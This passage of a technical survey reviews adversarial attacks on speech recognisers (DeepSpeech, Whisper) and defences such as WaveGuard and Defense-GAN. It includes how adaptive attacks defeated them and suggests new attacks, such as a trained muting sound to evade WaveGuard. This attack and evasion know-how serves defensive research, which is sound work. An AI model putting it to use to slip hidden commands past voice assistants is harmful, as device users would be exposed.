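
Hussain and colleagues ran the attack on the same 100 Common Voice clips and with the same detection thresholds as before. "Exact phrase" in the table is the share of adversarial clips that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as the target phrase, first without and then with the transformation.

| Transformation | Starting bound | Mean peak | Loudness relative to speech | Exact phrase, without / with | AUC | Accuracy |
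|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% / – | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% / 72% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% / 81% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Down-sampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% / 78% | 0.31 | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% / 0% | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% / 0% | 0.94 | 86% |
| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% / 0% | 0.92 | 84% |
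| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% / 0% | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% / 31% | 0.48 | 50% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% / 73% | 0.21 | 50% |

Filtering, quantisation and down-sampling all failed against perturbations more than 31 dB quieter than the original audio, a gap Carlini and Wagner compare to that between speech and background noise in a quiet room. Compared with no defence, the attacker's perturbations had to be only 1.2 dB louder to defeat filtering, 8.6 dB louder for quantisation and 12.6 dB louder for down-sampling. The last two increases are similar to the 10 to 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner needed for their adversarial examples to keep working after random noise and MP3 compression.

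An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector does worse than guessing, because it tends to rank benign clips as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Suppose that the CER between the two transcripts is 0.04 and 0.08 for two benign clips, because the transformation changed a few letters, and 0 and 0.05 for two adversarial clips. The adversarial clip has the higher CER in only one of the four adversarial-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.25. This can easily happen because the adaptive attack optimises adversarial clips to make their two transcripts agree, and benign clips are not optimised this way. The AUC of 0.11 with quantisation means that an adversarial clip had a higher CER than a benign one in only about one in nine pairs.

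A defender could in theory reverse the rule and flag transcripts that agree too well, which would turn 0.11 into 0.89 on these clips. But the reversed rule would also flag benign recordings whose transcripts don't change under a transformation, and the attacker could respond by making the transcripts differ by a few letters.

The mel transformation and LPC did much better. At a bound of 500, no transformed recording was transcribed as the exact phrase, so the bound never shrank and the mean peak stayed at 500. Hussain and colleagues count a defence as broken when its AUC is 0.5 or lower. Breaking the mel transformation took a mean peak of 2,461 and breaking LPC took 2,167, both more than 25 times the peak needed without a defence. They recommend the mel transformation for voice assistants because, under adaptive attack, it caught the most adversarial clips at very low false-alarm rates.

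### How strong was the attack?

An attacker needs recordings that produce the command and stay below the detection threshold, and can get them without pushing the AUC down to 0.5. The accuracy figures give some idea of how many there were. Against Carlini and Wagner's original attack, WaveGuard had classified every clip correctly with both the mel transformation and LPC, so neither raised a false alarm on the 100 benign clips. The adaptive test used the same benign clips and thresholds, so all of its errors should be adversarial clips that WaveGuard missed. At a bound of 500, the mel transformation's accuracy was 95.5% on 200 clips, which is nine errors. By this count, it missed nine of the 100 adversarial clips and LPC missed 28. At a bound of 1,000, they missed 32 and 55 respectively.

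Some of the missed clips did not produce the command. But for LPC at a bound of 1,000, 72 clips produced the exact command and 55 escaped detection, so at least 27 did both. LPC therefore let through more than a quarter of the attacks at an AUC of 0.77, well before it counted as broken.

The search's condition for success was also stricter than necessary, because it required the transformed recording to give the exact phrase. The phrase "browse to evil dot com" has 22 characters, and WaveGuard's threshold for the mel transformation is 0.33, so the transformed transcript could differ from the phrase by seven edits (7/22 ≈ 0.32) without raising an alarm. In the test at a bound of 4,000, all 100 untransformed recordings gave the command, and the accuracy of 50% implies that WaveGuard flagged none of them, yet only 31 met the search's condition. The search lowers the bound only when that condition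 holds, so a search that used WaveGuard's actual threshold could probably have found quieter perturbations. The peak of 2,461 is best read as an upper limit on what the attacker needs.

The search's failure to satisfy both losses at a bound of 500 is weak evidence that no such perturbation exists, because the search often failed to satisfy even the first loss. With the mel transformation, only 34% of the recordings gave the target phrase before the transformation. Without the second loss, the same search succeeded on every clip at a mean peak of 81, so perturbations under 500 that satisfy the first loss exist for every clip.

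The cause may be how the search combines the losses. Hussain and colleagues weighted them equally because their values were similar, but two losses of similar value can have gradients of very different sizes. Step 3 uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so whichever loss has the larger gradient at a given sample determines which way that sample moves. A noisy gradient from the Griffin-Lim loop could outweigh a useful one from the other loss. Obvious remedies include solving the first loss and then gradually increasing the weight of the second, or restarting from several random perturbations. Hussain and colleagues report results for only one choice of weights, step size and number of steps.

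The mel transformation may still be a stronger defence than filtering. Success on the untransformed recordings rose from 34% to 53% to 100% as the bound increased, which suggests that loudness limited this attack. A better attack would probably still need a louder perturbation than it would without the defence, but how much louder is unknown.

### Are sentences harder to attack than image labels?

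Hussain and colleagues think WaveGuard is resilient partly because an exact sentence is harder to force than an image label. They add that a recurrent network's output for one frame depends on other frames, and argue that this is why adaptive attackers need a significant amount of perturbation "even for simple transformation functions".

Filtering does not fit this explanation, because it raised the mean peak only from 81 to 92, or about 1 dB. Another transformation raised it by about 30 dB. All five transformations protected the same recogniser against the same target phrases, so the length of the output cannot by itself explain this gap, and differences between the transformations must account for most of it. Filtering leaves most of the waveform in the speech band unchanged, while the mel transformation and LPC discard the waveform and build a new one. Rebuilding the audio could still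 be a better defence for sentences than for single labels. Testing this would mean placing the same mel transformation in front of a sentence recogniser and a one-word classifier, and attacking both equally hard.

The argument also applies only to targeted attacks, the only kind that Hussain and colleagues adapted to WaveGuard. An attacker who just wants a wrong transcript can use any of a vast number of wrong sentences, as long as the transformed recording gives a similar one, so in this case a long output gives the attacker more freedom. A targeted attack is also easier when the target is within a few letters of the real sentence. WaveGuard then doesn't flag the recording even if the transformation restores the original sentence, so the attacker doesn't need the second loss.

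As further evidence that speech is different, Hussain and colleagues report that attacks on an undefended recogniser do not carry over to a defended one. They amplified perturbations made for DeepSpeech alone to peaks of between 1,000 and 8,000. WaveGuard's AUC stayed at 0.99 with both the mel transformation and LPC, even when the perturbation was only 5.4 dB quieter than the speech. This shows that loudness alone will not defeat these transformations. But the perturbations were designed without regard to the defence, so amplifying them is not an adaptive attack, and the result provides little evidence about how sentences compare with image labels.

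### Loudness and audibility

At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is about one-sixth of the speech's peak, and most listeners would presumably notice it. The practical case for the mel transformation and LPC depends on listeners noticing, since both defences fail when the perturbation is loud enough. Hussain and colleagues judged audibility from loudness figures, without a listening test. A natural next attack would combine Qin and colleagues' masking method with the adaptive objective, to test whether a perturbation must be audible to survive the mel transformation or only needs a high peak.

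Some attackers may not need to make their noise inaudible, because people who hear odd noise in a song may not suspect a command. Hussain and colleagues cite *Devil's Whisper*, an attack that embeds commands in music and plays them to devices such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa. It succeeded with 98% of its target commands. The adaptive tests used only short clips of speech, four target phrases and DeepSpeech. They did not include Lingvo, which Hussain and colleagues had used in the earlier tests.

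### Later attacks

Most of the attacks that other researchers have since tried against WaveGuard or its transformations were developed to fool recognisers and then tested against a defence. One example is Wu and Rajan's frequency-masking attack, which held WaveGuard's AUC to between 0.52 and 0.56. It makes no use of WaveGuard's design and, in its fastest form, takes 2.5 seconds per clip, compared with 780 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. WaveGuard's AUC was also only 0.65 against an earlier untargeted attack by Abdullah and colleagues, which removes quiet components of the recording.

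These AUCs make WaveGuard look slightly worse than it is. Wu and Rajan count an attack as successful if it changes even one word, and between 10% and 16% of their examples did not change DeepSpeech's transcript at all, so no system needs to detect them. Even so, the average WER was between 0.39 and 0.44, so a typical example seriously damaged the transcript. This supports the suspicion that WaveGuard's main weakness is untargeted attacks, which its adaptive evaluation did not include.

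*PhantomSound* (2023) attacks commercial recognisers by inserting fragments of speech sounds. The paper tested the attack against quantisation with levels 256, 512 and 1,024 apart, the widest of which matches WaveGuard's 6-bit version. Quantisation helped only IBM's service out of the four tested, and the attack still succeeded there 47% of the time at the widest spacing. A low-pass filter had almost no effect on any of them. The test did not compare transcripts as WaveGuard does, but WaveGuard would also miss a phrase that survives the transformation, so the results are discouraging for a detector that uses quantisation.

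Other attacks have been tested against milder versions of WaveGuard's transformations. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) optimises each adversarial example on several surrogate recognisers and tests the attack against down-sampling to 14, 12 and 10 kHz. WaveGuard down-samples to 6 kHz, which removes far more of the perturbation.

Transcript comparison has done better as a second check behind another detector. *DistriBlock* (2023) detects attacks from the probabilities a recogniser assigns to possible outputs, using measures such as their average uncertainty. Adaptive attacks on this detector either failed to evade it or needed so much noise that comparing transcripts before and after a noise filter exposed them. But the attacks were designed to evade only the first detector, so they did not test the pair against an attacker who optimised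 against both.

#### Whisper

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested WaveGuard's processing with Whisper-small, a much newer recogniser than DeepSpeech. Its own attack is untargeted and changes learned speech features from the WavLM network by up to 10% of their size. The attack backpropagates gradients from Whisper through the vocoder to these features, and 50 steps take about ten seconds per clip. Ten volunteers compared adversarial clips with the originals in pairs and found 86% of them indistinguishable.

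The comparison includes three attacks that add a signal to the waveform. PGD takes repeated small gradient steps, MI-FGSM adds momentum to them, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby inputs. Another attack, from *Muting Whisper* (2024), places a fixed 0.64-second sound before the speech. The sound imitates Whisper's internal marker for the end of a text, so Whisper stops before transcribing anything. The table gives error rates in per cent against the true transcript, using WER for English and CER for Mandarin.

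| Attack | English, undefended | English, WaveGuard | Mandarin, undefended | Mandarin, WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.76 | 6.29 | 7.74 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 15.47 | 69.01 | 12.67 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 32.25 | 79.87 | 59.45 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 55.36 | 80.36 | 57.13 |
| Muting sound | 99.52 | 7.62 | 94.47 | 6.89 |
| Feature attack | 75.43 | 57.03 | 72.25 | 70.34 |

WaveGuard's processing removed most of PGD's effect and almost all of the muting sound's, but it did little against the feature attack, especially in Mandarin. In English, VMI-FGSM did almost as well as the feature attack, so attacks that perturb the waveform directly can also survive this processing. The attacks were not equally loud, however. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* chose each attack's strength separately, subject to a minimum score on three automatic measures of speech quality.

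These figures measure recovery, and WaveGuard could perform differently as a detector. The clearest example is the muting sound, where Whisper returns almost nothing without the transformation and nearly the whole sentence with it. The CER between an empty transcript and any sentence is 1, so WaveGuard should catch this attack almost every time. For the feature attack, both transcripts are badly wrong, but the error rates do not measure how much they differ from each other. If they differ enough, WaveGuard would still flag the input.

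None of the attacks in this comparison took WaveGuard into account. There appears to be no published adaptive attack on WaveGuard's transcript comparison for Whisper or any other recogniser of its generation. A natural first attempt would be to train the muting sound to make Whisper return an empty transcript both with and without the transformation, which would leave WaveGuard no difference to flag.

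## Defense-GAN: replacing an input with the nearest output of a generator

WaveGuard's two strongest transformations, the mel spectrogram and LPC, discard the waveform and build a new one by a fixed formula. Defense-GAN also replaces its input, but picks the replacement from the outputs of a network trained on clean data. It is a purifier, so the classifier processes only the replacement. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) designed it for image classifiers, and others later adapted it to speech.

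### The manifold argument

A one-second recording has 16,000 samples with 65,536 possible values each, so there are about 10^77,000 possible recordings. Nearly all of them are hiss. Speech fills a tiny part of this space, because a vocal tract cannot produce arbitrary sequences of samples. Researchers often picture natural data as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface might change the speaker's pitch or turn one word into another. A recording that has been moved off the surface no longer has the structure of natural audio, even if nobody can hear the difference.

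According to the manifold argument, adversarial perturbations work by pushing an input off this surface. A recogniser trained only on natural recordings has had no training examples from off the surface, so its output there can be wildly wrong. A defence that moves the input back to the nearest point on the surface should therefore remove the perturbation's effect. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples for images do leave the manifold, which supports the first part of this argument. It also found that an attacker can compute adversarial examples that stay on the manifold.

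Nobody has a formula for the surface, so the defender needs an approximation learned from examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, can provide one. It consists of two networks. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent vector, into a synthetic image or recording. The discriminator D takes a real or synthetic example and estimates the probability that it is real. The two networks train in alternation on the same quantity:

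V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples x and the second over random latent vectors z. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. V would be close to zero if D were always right, and 2 · log 0.5, or about −1.39, if D could do no better than output 0.5 every time. In theory the game ends at this second value, with the generator's outputs distributed exactly like the real data, but in practice it may not. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that the convergence result assumes each player can change its function directly, whereas real training can only adjust a network's weights. The standard guarantees for such games no longer hold with neural networks, according to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

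Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably. Its discriminator gives each example a score instead of a probability, and V is the difference between the average scores of real and synthetic examples.

The range of G, the set of everything it can produce, then stands in for the manifold. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that, with large enough networks and successful training, the average distance from a real example to the nearest output of G shrinks to zero. Under those conditions, the defence would hardly alter clean inputs. They also hypothesise, but do not prove, that replacing an input will reduce an adversarial perturbation.

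### Searching for the nearest output

Given a trained generator and an input x, Defense-GAN works as follows:

1. Choose a random latent vector z.
2. Compute G(z) and its squared distance from the input, ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
3. Move z a small step in the direction that reduces this distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken L steps.
5. Run the search from R random starts and keep z*, the latent vector whose output is closest to x.
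6. Classify G(z*) instead of x.

The defender runs much the same search as Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech, but adjusts a latent vector instead of a recording.

Samangouei and colleagues varied L and R on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises a classifier's loss. They set the amount to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker had no access to the target classifier and computed the perturbation on a substitute. The table gives accuracy for a classifier trained on the generator's reconstructions.

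| Steps (L) | Restarts (R) | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

Restarts matter because the distance has many local minima. A search that starts near the latent vectors for a 1 may settle on a slanted 1 when the input was a 7. With only one start, the defence misclassified nearly 30% of clean digits.

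More steps kept improving the reconstruction of clean digits, but accuracy under attack peaked at around 400 steps and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search reproduces some of the perturbation as well as the digit. Stopping early is therefore part of the defence. The fall also suggests that the generator can produce images containing part of the perturbation, even though this attack was not designed to stay within the generator's range. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

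The search took between 0.04 and 0.83 seconds per image on one graphics card, depending on L and R. The restarts can run in parallel, but the steps within each restart must run one after another.

The defender can also detect adversarial inputs by flagging any whose final distance ‖G(z*) − x‖₂² exceeds a threshold, since clean images should lie closer to the generator's range than adversarial ones. This worked well against FGSM when L and R were large, but very small perturbations were difficult to detect without many false alarms.

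### A linear example

The strengths and weaknesses of this method are easier to see if the generator is linear. Suppose that its range is a flat 128-dimensional subspace of the 16,000-dimensional space of one-second clips. The latent vector has the same length in a later speech defence by Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks*, though its generator produces spectrograms. The nearest point in a flat subspace is the orthogonal projection P, which a single matrix multiplication computes exactly. For speech s and perturbation δ,

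P(s + δ) = Ps + Pδ

so the defence acts on the two separately.

If δ points in a random direction, its energy is on average spread evenly over 16,000 perpendicular directions. The projection keeps only 128 of them, so 128/16,000, or 0.8%, of the energy survives. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy, so about 9% of the amplitude survives, which makes the perturbation 21 dB quieter.

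Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for neural generators with random weights. If Gaussian noise is added to an image in the generator's range, a gradient search much like Defense-GAN's reduces the noise energy to a fraction proportional to k/n, where k is the length of the latent vector and n is the number of pixels. The factor of proportionality depends on the network's depth and, more weakly, on its size.

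However, an attacker who knows the subspace can pick a δ inside it instead of a random one. Then Pδ = δ, and all of the perturbation survives.

An attacker who stays inside the subspace could still need a larger perturbation. Suppose the recogniser's loss is roughly linear near s, with gradient g. A perturbation of length ε can raise the loss by up to ε‖g‖ if it may point in any direction, but only by up to ε‖Pg‖ if it must stay in the subspace. If g pointed in a random direction, ‖Pg‖ would be about 9% of ‖g‖, and the attacker would need 11 times the amplitude for the same effect. The actual factor is probably smaller, because a recogniser has to respond to the changes that turn one word into another, and a subspace that represents speech well must contain many of those changes.

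The projection also damages the speech. A randomly chosen subspace would also keep only 0.8% of the speech's energy, so the defender has to fit the subspace to real speech, and even a good fit leaves something out. If the subspace captures 90% of a clip's energy, the error is only 10 dB below the speech. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations peaked on average 31 dB below the speech. If their energy was also 31 dB lower, the defence would change the clip about 126 times as much, in energy, as the attacker did. The subspace would have to capture 99.92% of the speech's energy for the defence's error to be as small as the attacker's perturbation. A recogniser may tolerate the defence's error better, since it isn't designed to cause mistakes, but it can still make recognition less accurate.

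Lengthening the latent vector reduces this error but lets more noise through. With 1,280 dimensions instead of 128, 8% of a random perturbation's energy would remain.

### Representation error

Representation error is the distance between a real example and the generator's nearest output. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) attributes it to the generator's architecture, its training and biases in the training data. The error occurs even for images similar to the training set. It can be especially large for unusual images, because the discriminator penalises the generator for producing anything that looks unlike the training data. A speech generator whose training data included few speakers with a particular accent would probably reconstruct that accent badly for the same reason.

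Samangouei and colleagues' results show signs of this error. If reconstructions were almost identical to the originals, a classifier trained on originals should label them as accurately as one trained on reconstructions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the classifier trained on originals labelled 83.7% of clean reconstructions correctly after 200 search steps, compared with 91.5% for the one trained on reconstructions. Part of this gap came from stopping the search early, but after 1,600 steps the accuracies were still 91.3% and 96.4%. On digits, which are simpler, the two classifiers were nearly equal after 1,600 steps. Athalye and colleagues note that Defense-GAN's designers did not show that it works on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

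Training the classifier on reconstructions narrows the gap, but the defender then loses one advantage of purification, being able to add it to an existing model without retraining.

*Invertible generative models for inverse problems* offers a different remedy, a generator with practically no representation error on natural images. If this generator replaced the GAN in Defense-GAN, it would probably not remove any adversarial perturbations. An invertible network has a latent vector for every image, including adversarial ones, so the nearest output to an adversarial image is that same image. The defender would need another rule, such as preferring more probable latent vectors. Defense-GAN can remove perturbations only because its generator cannot produce every image, and some of the images it cannot produce will be legitimate.

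### Why the first white-box tests looked so good

Samangouei and colleagues also tested Defense-GAN against attackers who knew everything about the classifier and the defence, including the random starts. On MNIST, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, Defense-GAN kept accuracy between 95.6% and 98.9% under FGSM and between 91.6% and 98.9% under Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack for images. Without a defence, accuracy under these attacks was between 2% and 33%. On a harder task, classifying photographs of faces by gender, Defense-GAN's accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 75% to 82%.

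To compute a gradient, this attacker has to differentiate through the defender's whole search. Each latent vector depends on the one before it, so the chain rule runs back through 200 steps, each of which involves the generator. Samangouei and colleagues considered this difficulty a source of robustness.

Two features of the results suggest that the attacks were failing to find a useful gradient. At the same FGSM strength of 0.3, attackers without access to the classifier reduced accuracy to between 88% and 94%, lower than fully informed attackers did. An informed attacker can always run the uninformed attack, so Athalye and colleagues treat this pattern as a symptom of unusable gradients. They also point out that Carlini and Wagner's attack had no limit on the size of its perturbation. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with a picture of an 8, so a working attack should always succeed,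 yet this one fooled the strongest defended model less than 5% of the time and the weakest only 30% of the time.

### Adversarial examples inside the range

Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN in two ways, both on MNIST. They first asked whether the principle would hold if the defender could always find the nearest output. To avoid differentiating through the search, they looked for an adversarial example among the generator's own outputs:

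minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generator's output close to the original digit, and the second, ℓ, is low when the classifier mislabels that output. A perfect projection would return the output unchanged, since it already lies in the generator's range. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish or explode.

This search succeeded for every image, in less than a minute each. The mean perturbation, measured as the L2 norm divided by 784 (the number of pixels), was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. Athalye and colleagues calculate that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would make the attacker's perturbation only 1.46 times as large. This increase is small for a defence that confines the attacker to the range of a generator, which suggests that the generator can make most of the changes a digit classifier responds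 to.

Such examples would also defeat the distance-based detector. An image produced by the generator is at zero distance from the generator's range, while a real digit is usually some distance away, so with a perfect search the adversarial image would score as more natural than the real one.

The same examples failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so it tends to return a slightly different image even when the input is already in the generator's range, and the classifier often labels the returned image correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran a second attack, using BPDA on the defence as implemented, which reduced accuracy to 55% with perturbations of up to 0.0051. That limit corresponds to an L2 norm of about 4.0 before dividing by the number of pixels, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.14 or turning 16 pixels from black to white.

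The attack that defeats Defense-GAN in principle failed against the implementation, and a second attack that did work succeeded less than half the time. Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from the inaccuracy of its search, which is an odd thing for a defence to depend on. In a 2018 talk, Carlini presented defeating Defense-GAN completely as an open problem.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, solved it in a later revision of their paper by allowing for the inaccuracy. Their attack also searches the generator's range, but it requires the image to fool the classifier even after a small random displacement:

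maximise E[ℓ(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂)], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here τ is random noise, σ sets the length of the displacement, and ℓ is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The attack starts from the output nearest to x. At each step it averages the loss over 100 random displacements, which is a form of EOT. If the classifier mislabels a whole neighbourhood of G(z), the attack works wherever in that neighbourhood the defender's search ends.

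This attack reduced accuracy to 3% against a Defense-GAN with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts, the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% against one with the original 200 steps and 10 restarts. Reconstructions from the shorter search vary more between runs, so Jalal and colleagues had to try larger displacements, with σ between 1 and 3.5 instead of 0.5. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still lists Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

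The limit of 0.0051 is about 2.7 times the mean perturbation needed without a defence. Defense-GAN may therefore still make attacks somewhat harder, but a test at a single limit does not show by how much.

### Would a better generator help?

Jalal and colleagues also give a geometric reason why improving the search would not be enough. Suppose that every real image lies within a distance η of the generator's range, that the defence rejects any input farther away than η, and that the attacker may change an image by up to ε. The clean and adversarial images are then each within η of their replacements and within ε of each other, so by the triangle inequality the replacements can be as much as 2η + ε apart. The defence can thus enlarge the attacker's change by up to 2η, and η is larger for a worse generator. Even with a perfect generator, where η is zero, the replacements can still differ by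 ε, so the classifier has to withstand changes of size ε between natural-looking images, which is the original problem on a smaller set.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* argues that resisting attacks on the manifold is essentially the same as generalising well. Adversarial examples on the manifold are ordinary mistakes that an attacker has found on purpose. A purifier cannot prevent them, because they contain nothing unnatural to remove. Speech recognisers do make such mistakes, as Lingvo got 41.4% of clean test sentences at least slightly wrong. An attacker who only wants a wrong transcript may therefore find a natural-sounding recording that produces one. It is much less clear from results on digits whether a natural-sounding recording close to a given clip could also produce a chosen command.

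One response is to train the classifier on examples from the generator's range. Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of latent vectors whose outputs look alike but receive different labels, and added them to adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked examples. On MNIST, their classifier was 96.3% accurate under a 40-step gradient attack with perturbations of L2 norm up to 1.5, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method they tested. This approach changes the classifier and no longer uses the generator to purify inputs.

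In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep the latent search but replace the GAN with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that generates an image in one step. Their search matches the structure of the input as well as its pixel values, and it penalises latent vectors that stray from the Gaussian distribution of the model's inputs. The classifier then labels the images generated from several latent vectors, and a vote decides the final label. On CIFAR-10, they report robust accuracy up to 18.7 percentage points above earlier methods against a gradient attack with EOT.

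Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence, and concluded from its failure that adversarial examples are hard to construct in the latent space of a well-trained diffusion model. To support this, they showed that generated images are statistically close to clean ones, while adversarial images are far from them. This is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches the generator's range, because that attacker's adversarial images are themselves generated. Defense-GAN also withstood its designers' white-box attacks, so Jalal and colleagues' search would be a more informative test, if run on the new generator with enough random displacement to cover the variation between its reconstructions.

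## Defense-GAN variants for speech recognition

Samangouei and colleagues designed Defense-GAN for images, so a natural way to use it on speech is to convert the recording into an image first. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) in Montreal published four defences that do this with spectrograms. Each searches for a latent vector from which the GAN generates a spectrogram similar to the recording's, then converts the generated spectrogram back into sound for the recogniser. The defences differ mainly in how they train the GAN, how they measure similarity during the search, and where they get the phase for the new waveform.

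### A recording in the class-conditional version

Esmaeilpour and colleagues published the class-conditional version first, in 2020. Its generator takes a class label as well as a latent vector, so one network can learn several kinds of output. The defence processes a recording as follows:

1. Compute a wavelet transform of the recording. Keep the strengths as a spectrogram and set the phases aside.
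2. Rescale the spectrogram to 128 × 128.
3. Search for the latent vector z*, a list of 128 numbers, whose generated spectrogram is closest to the recording's in chordal distance.
4. Generate the spectrogram G(z*).
5. Combine it with the phases from step 1 and invert the wavelet transform to get a waveform.
6. Transcribe that waveform.

Like the STFT, a wavelet transform shows how a signal's frequency content changes over time, but it uses short windows for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021) argue in *Cyclic Defense GAN Against Speech Adversarial Attacks* that wavelet spectrograms give a GAN more distinctive features to learn and make its training more stable.

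### Chordal distance

Samangouei and colleagues' search compares images pixel by pixel, while this one compares eigenvalues. It starts from the generalised Schur decomposition, which takes two square matrices M₁ and M₂, here two spectrograms, and makes both triangular:

QᴴM₁Z = T and QᴴM₂Z = S

Q and Z are unitary matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching, and ᴴ is the conjugate transpose. The eigenvalues of the pair are the ratios of the diagonal entries, λᵢ = tᵢᵢ/sᵢᵢ. Every ratio is 1 if the spectrograms are identical, and 2 if every entry of M₁ is twice the matching entry of M₂.

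Ratios behave badly when the lower number is close to zero. If t is 1 and s changes from 0.01 to 0.02, the ratio falls from 100 to 50, although very little has happened. Chordal distance corrects for this:

chord(λ, λ′) = |λ − λ′| / (√(1 + λ²) · √(1 + λ′²))

The change from 100 to 50 now counts as 0.01, while a change from 1 to 2 counts as 0.32. For real numbers, the formula gives the sine of the angle between two lines with slopes λ and λ′, so it never exceeds 1.

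A theorem in numerical analysis limits how far a perturbation of size ε can move an eigenvalue, measured in chordal distance. Esmaeilpour and colleagues write γ for the adjustment needed to satisfy that limit. With x for the recording's spectrogram, the defence looks for

z* = argmin ‖γ[G(z), x]‖₂²

Eigenvalues miss many of the differences between two spectrograms. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has the same eigenvalues as a copy with a 5 in the top right corner, so both eigenvalue ratios are 1, as they would be for two identical matrices. A search that compared only eigenvalues could therefore accept a spectrogram with energy in the wrong place. The decomposition also treats time and frequency as the two sides of a square matrix, so moving the same sentence slightly later in the clip can change the eigenvalues considerably.

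### Do adversarial examples occupy a region of their own?

The case for chordal distance comes from an earlier experiment in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks and Characterization of Adversarial Subspace*. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) attacked classifiers of environmental sounds from three standard collections. They applied eight attacks, most designed for images, directly to the spectrograms and calculated γ between each original spectrogram and its altered version. The mean γ was between 6 and 12 for the eight attacks, but only 0.5 for random Gaussian noise. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in a separate subspace, far from both clean and noisy sounds.

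Perturbation size does not obviously explain this gap. For the six attacks where the paper gives a norm, the adversarial perturbations had mean L2 norms between 4.0 and 6.4. The Gaussian noise had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05, which correspond to norms of about 8 to 38 on a 768 × 768 spectrogram. If both figures use the same scale, the noise was larger than the adversarial perturbations but needed a much smaller adjustment.

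The measurement is harder to interpret. A single chordal distance cannot exceed 1, so an adjustment of 6 to 12 must combine many eigenvalues in a way the paper does not explain. In addition, the theorem applies to the eigenvectors of the two spectrograms, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues report checking the limit with random unit-norm x and y instead.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues acknowledge that computing γ for a suspicious sound requires the clean original, which a defender doesn't have. For detection they instead trained a classifier on eigenvalues from pairs of clean and pairs of adversarial spectrograms. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.97 for the six attacks on a neural network, and 0.75 and 0.71 for the two on a support vector machine. It did better than four other detectors on six of the eight attacks. But these AUCs are well below what one would expect if clean and adversarial spectrograms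 really lay far apart, especially since none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

The speech defence also lacks a clean reference. Its search compares the generated spectrogram with that of the received recording, which may be adversarial. If it is, a smaller γ brings the output closer to the attacker's spectrogram, and only the generator's limited range keeps the perturbation out. If γ really is unusually sensitive to adversarial perturbations, that sensitivity could even work against the defender. Reproducing a faint perturbation barely reduces pixel distance, but it would reduce a more sensitive measure much more, so the search would tend to copy whatever part of the perturbation the generator can produce.

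Esmaeilpour and colleagues have themselves published an attack that makes a separate region look less likely. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021), in *Towards Robust Speech-to-Text Adversarial Attack*, add a condition to the usual optimisation that pulls the distribution of adversarial recordings towards that of the originals. It uses an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference in average score that any permitted scoring function f can find between two distributions P and Q:

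sup over f of (E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)])

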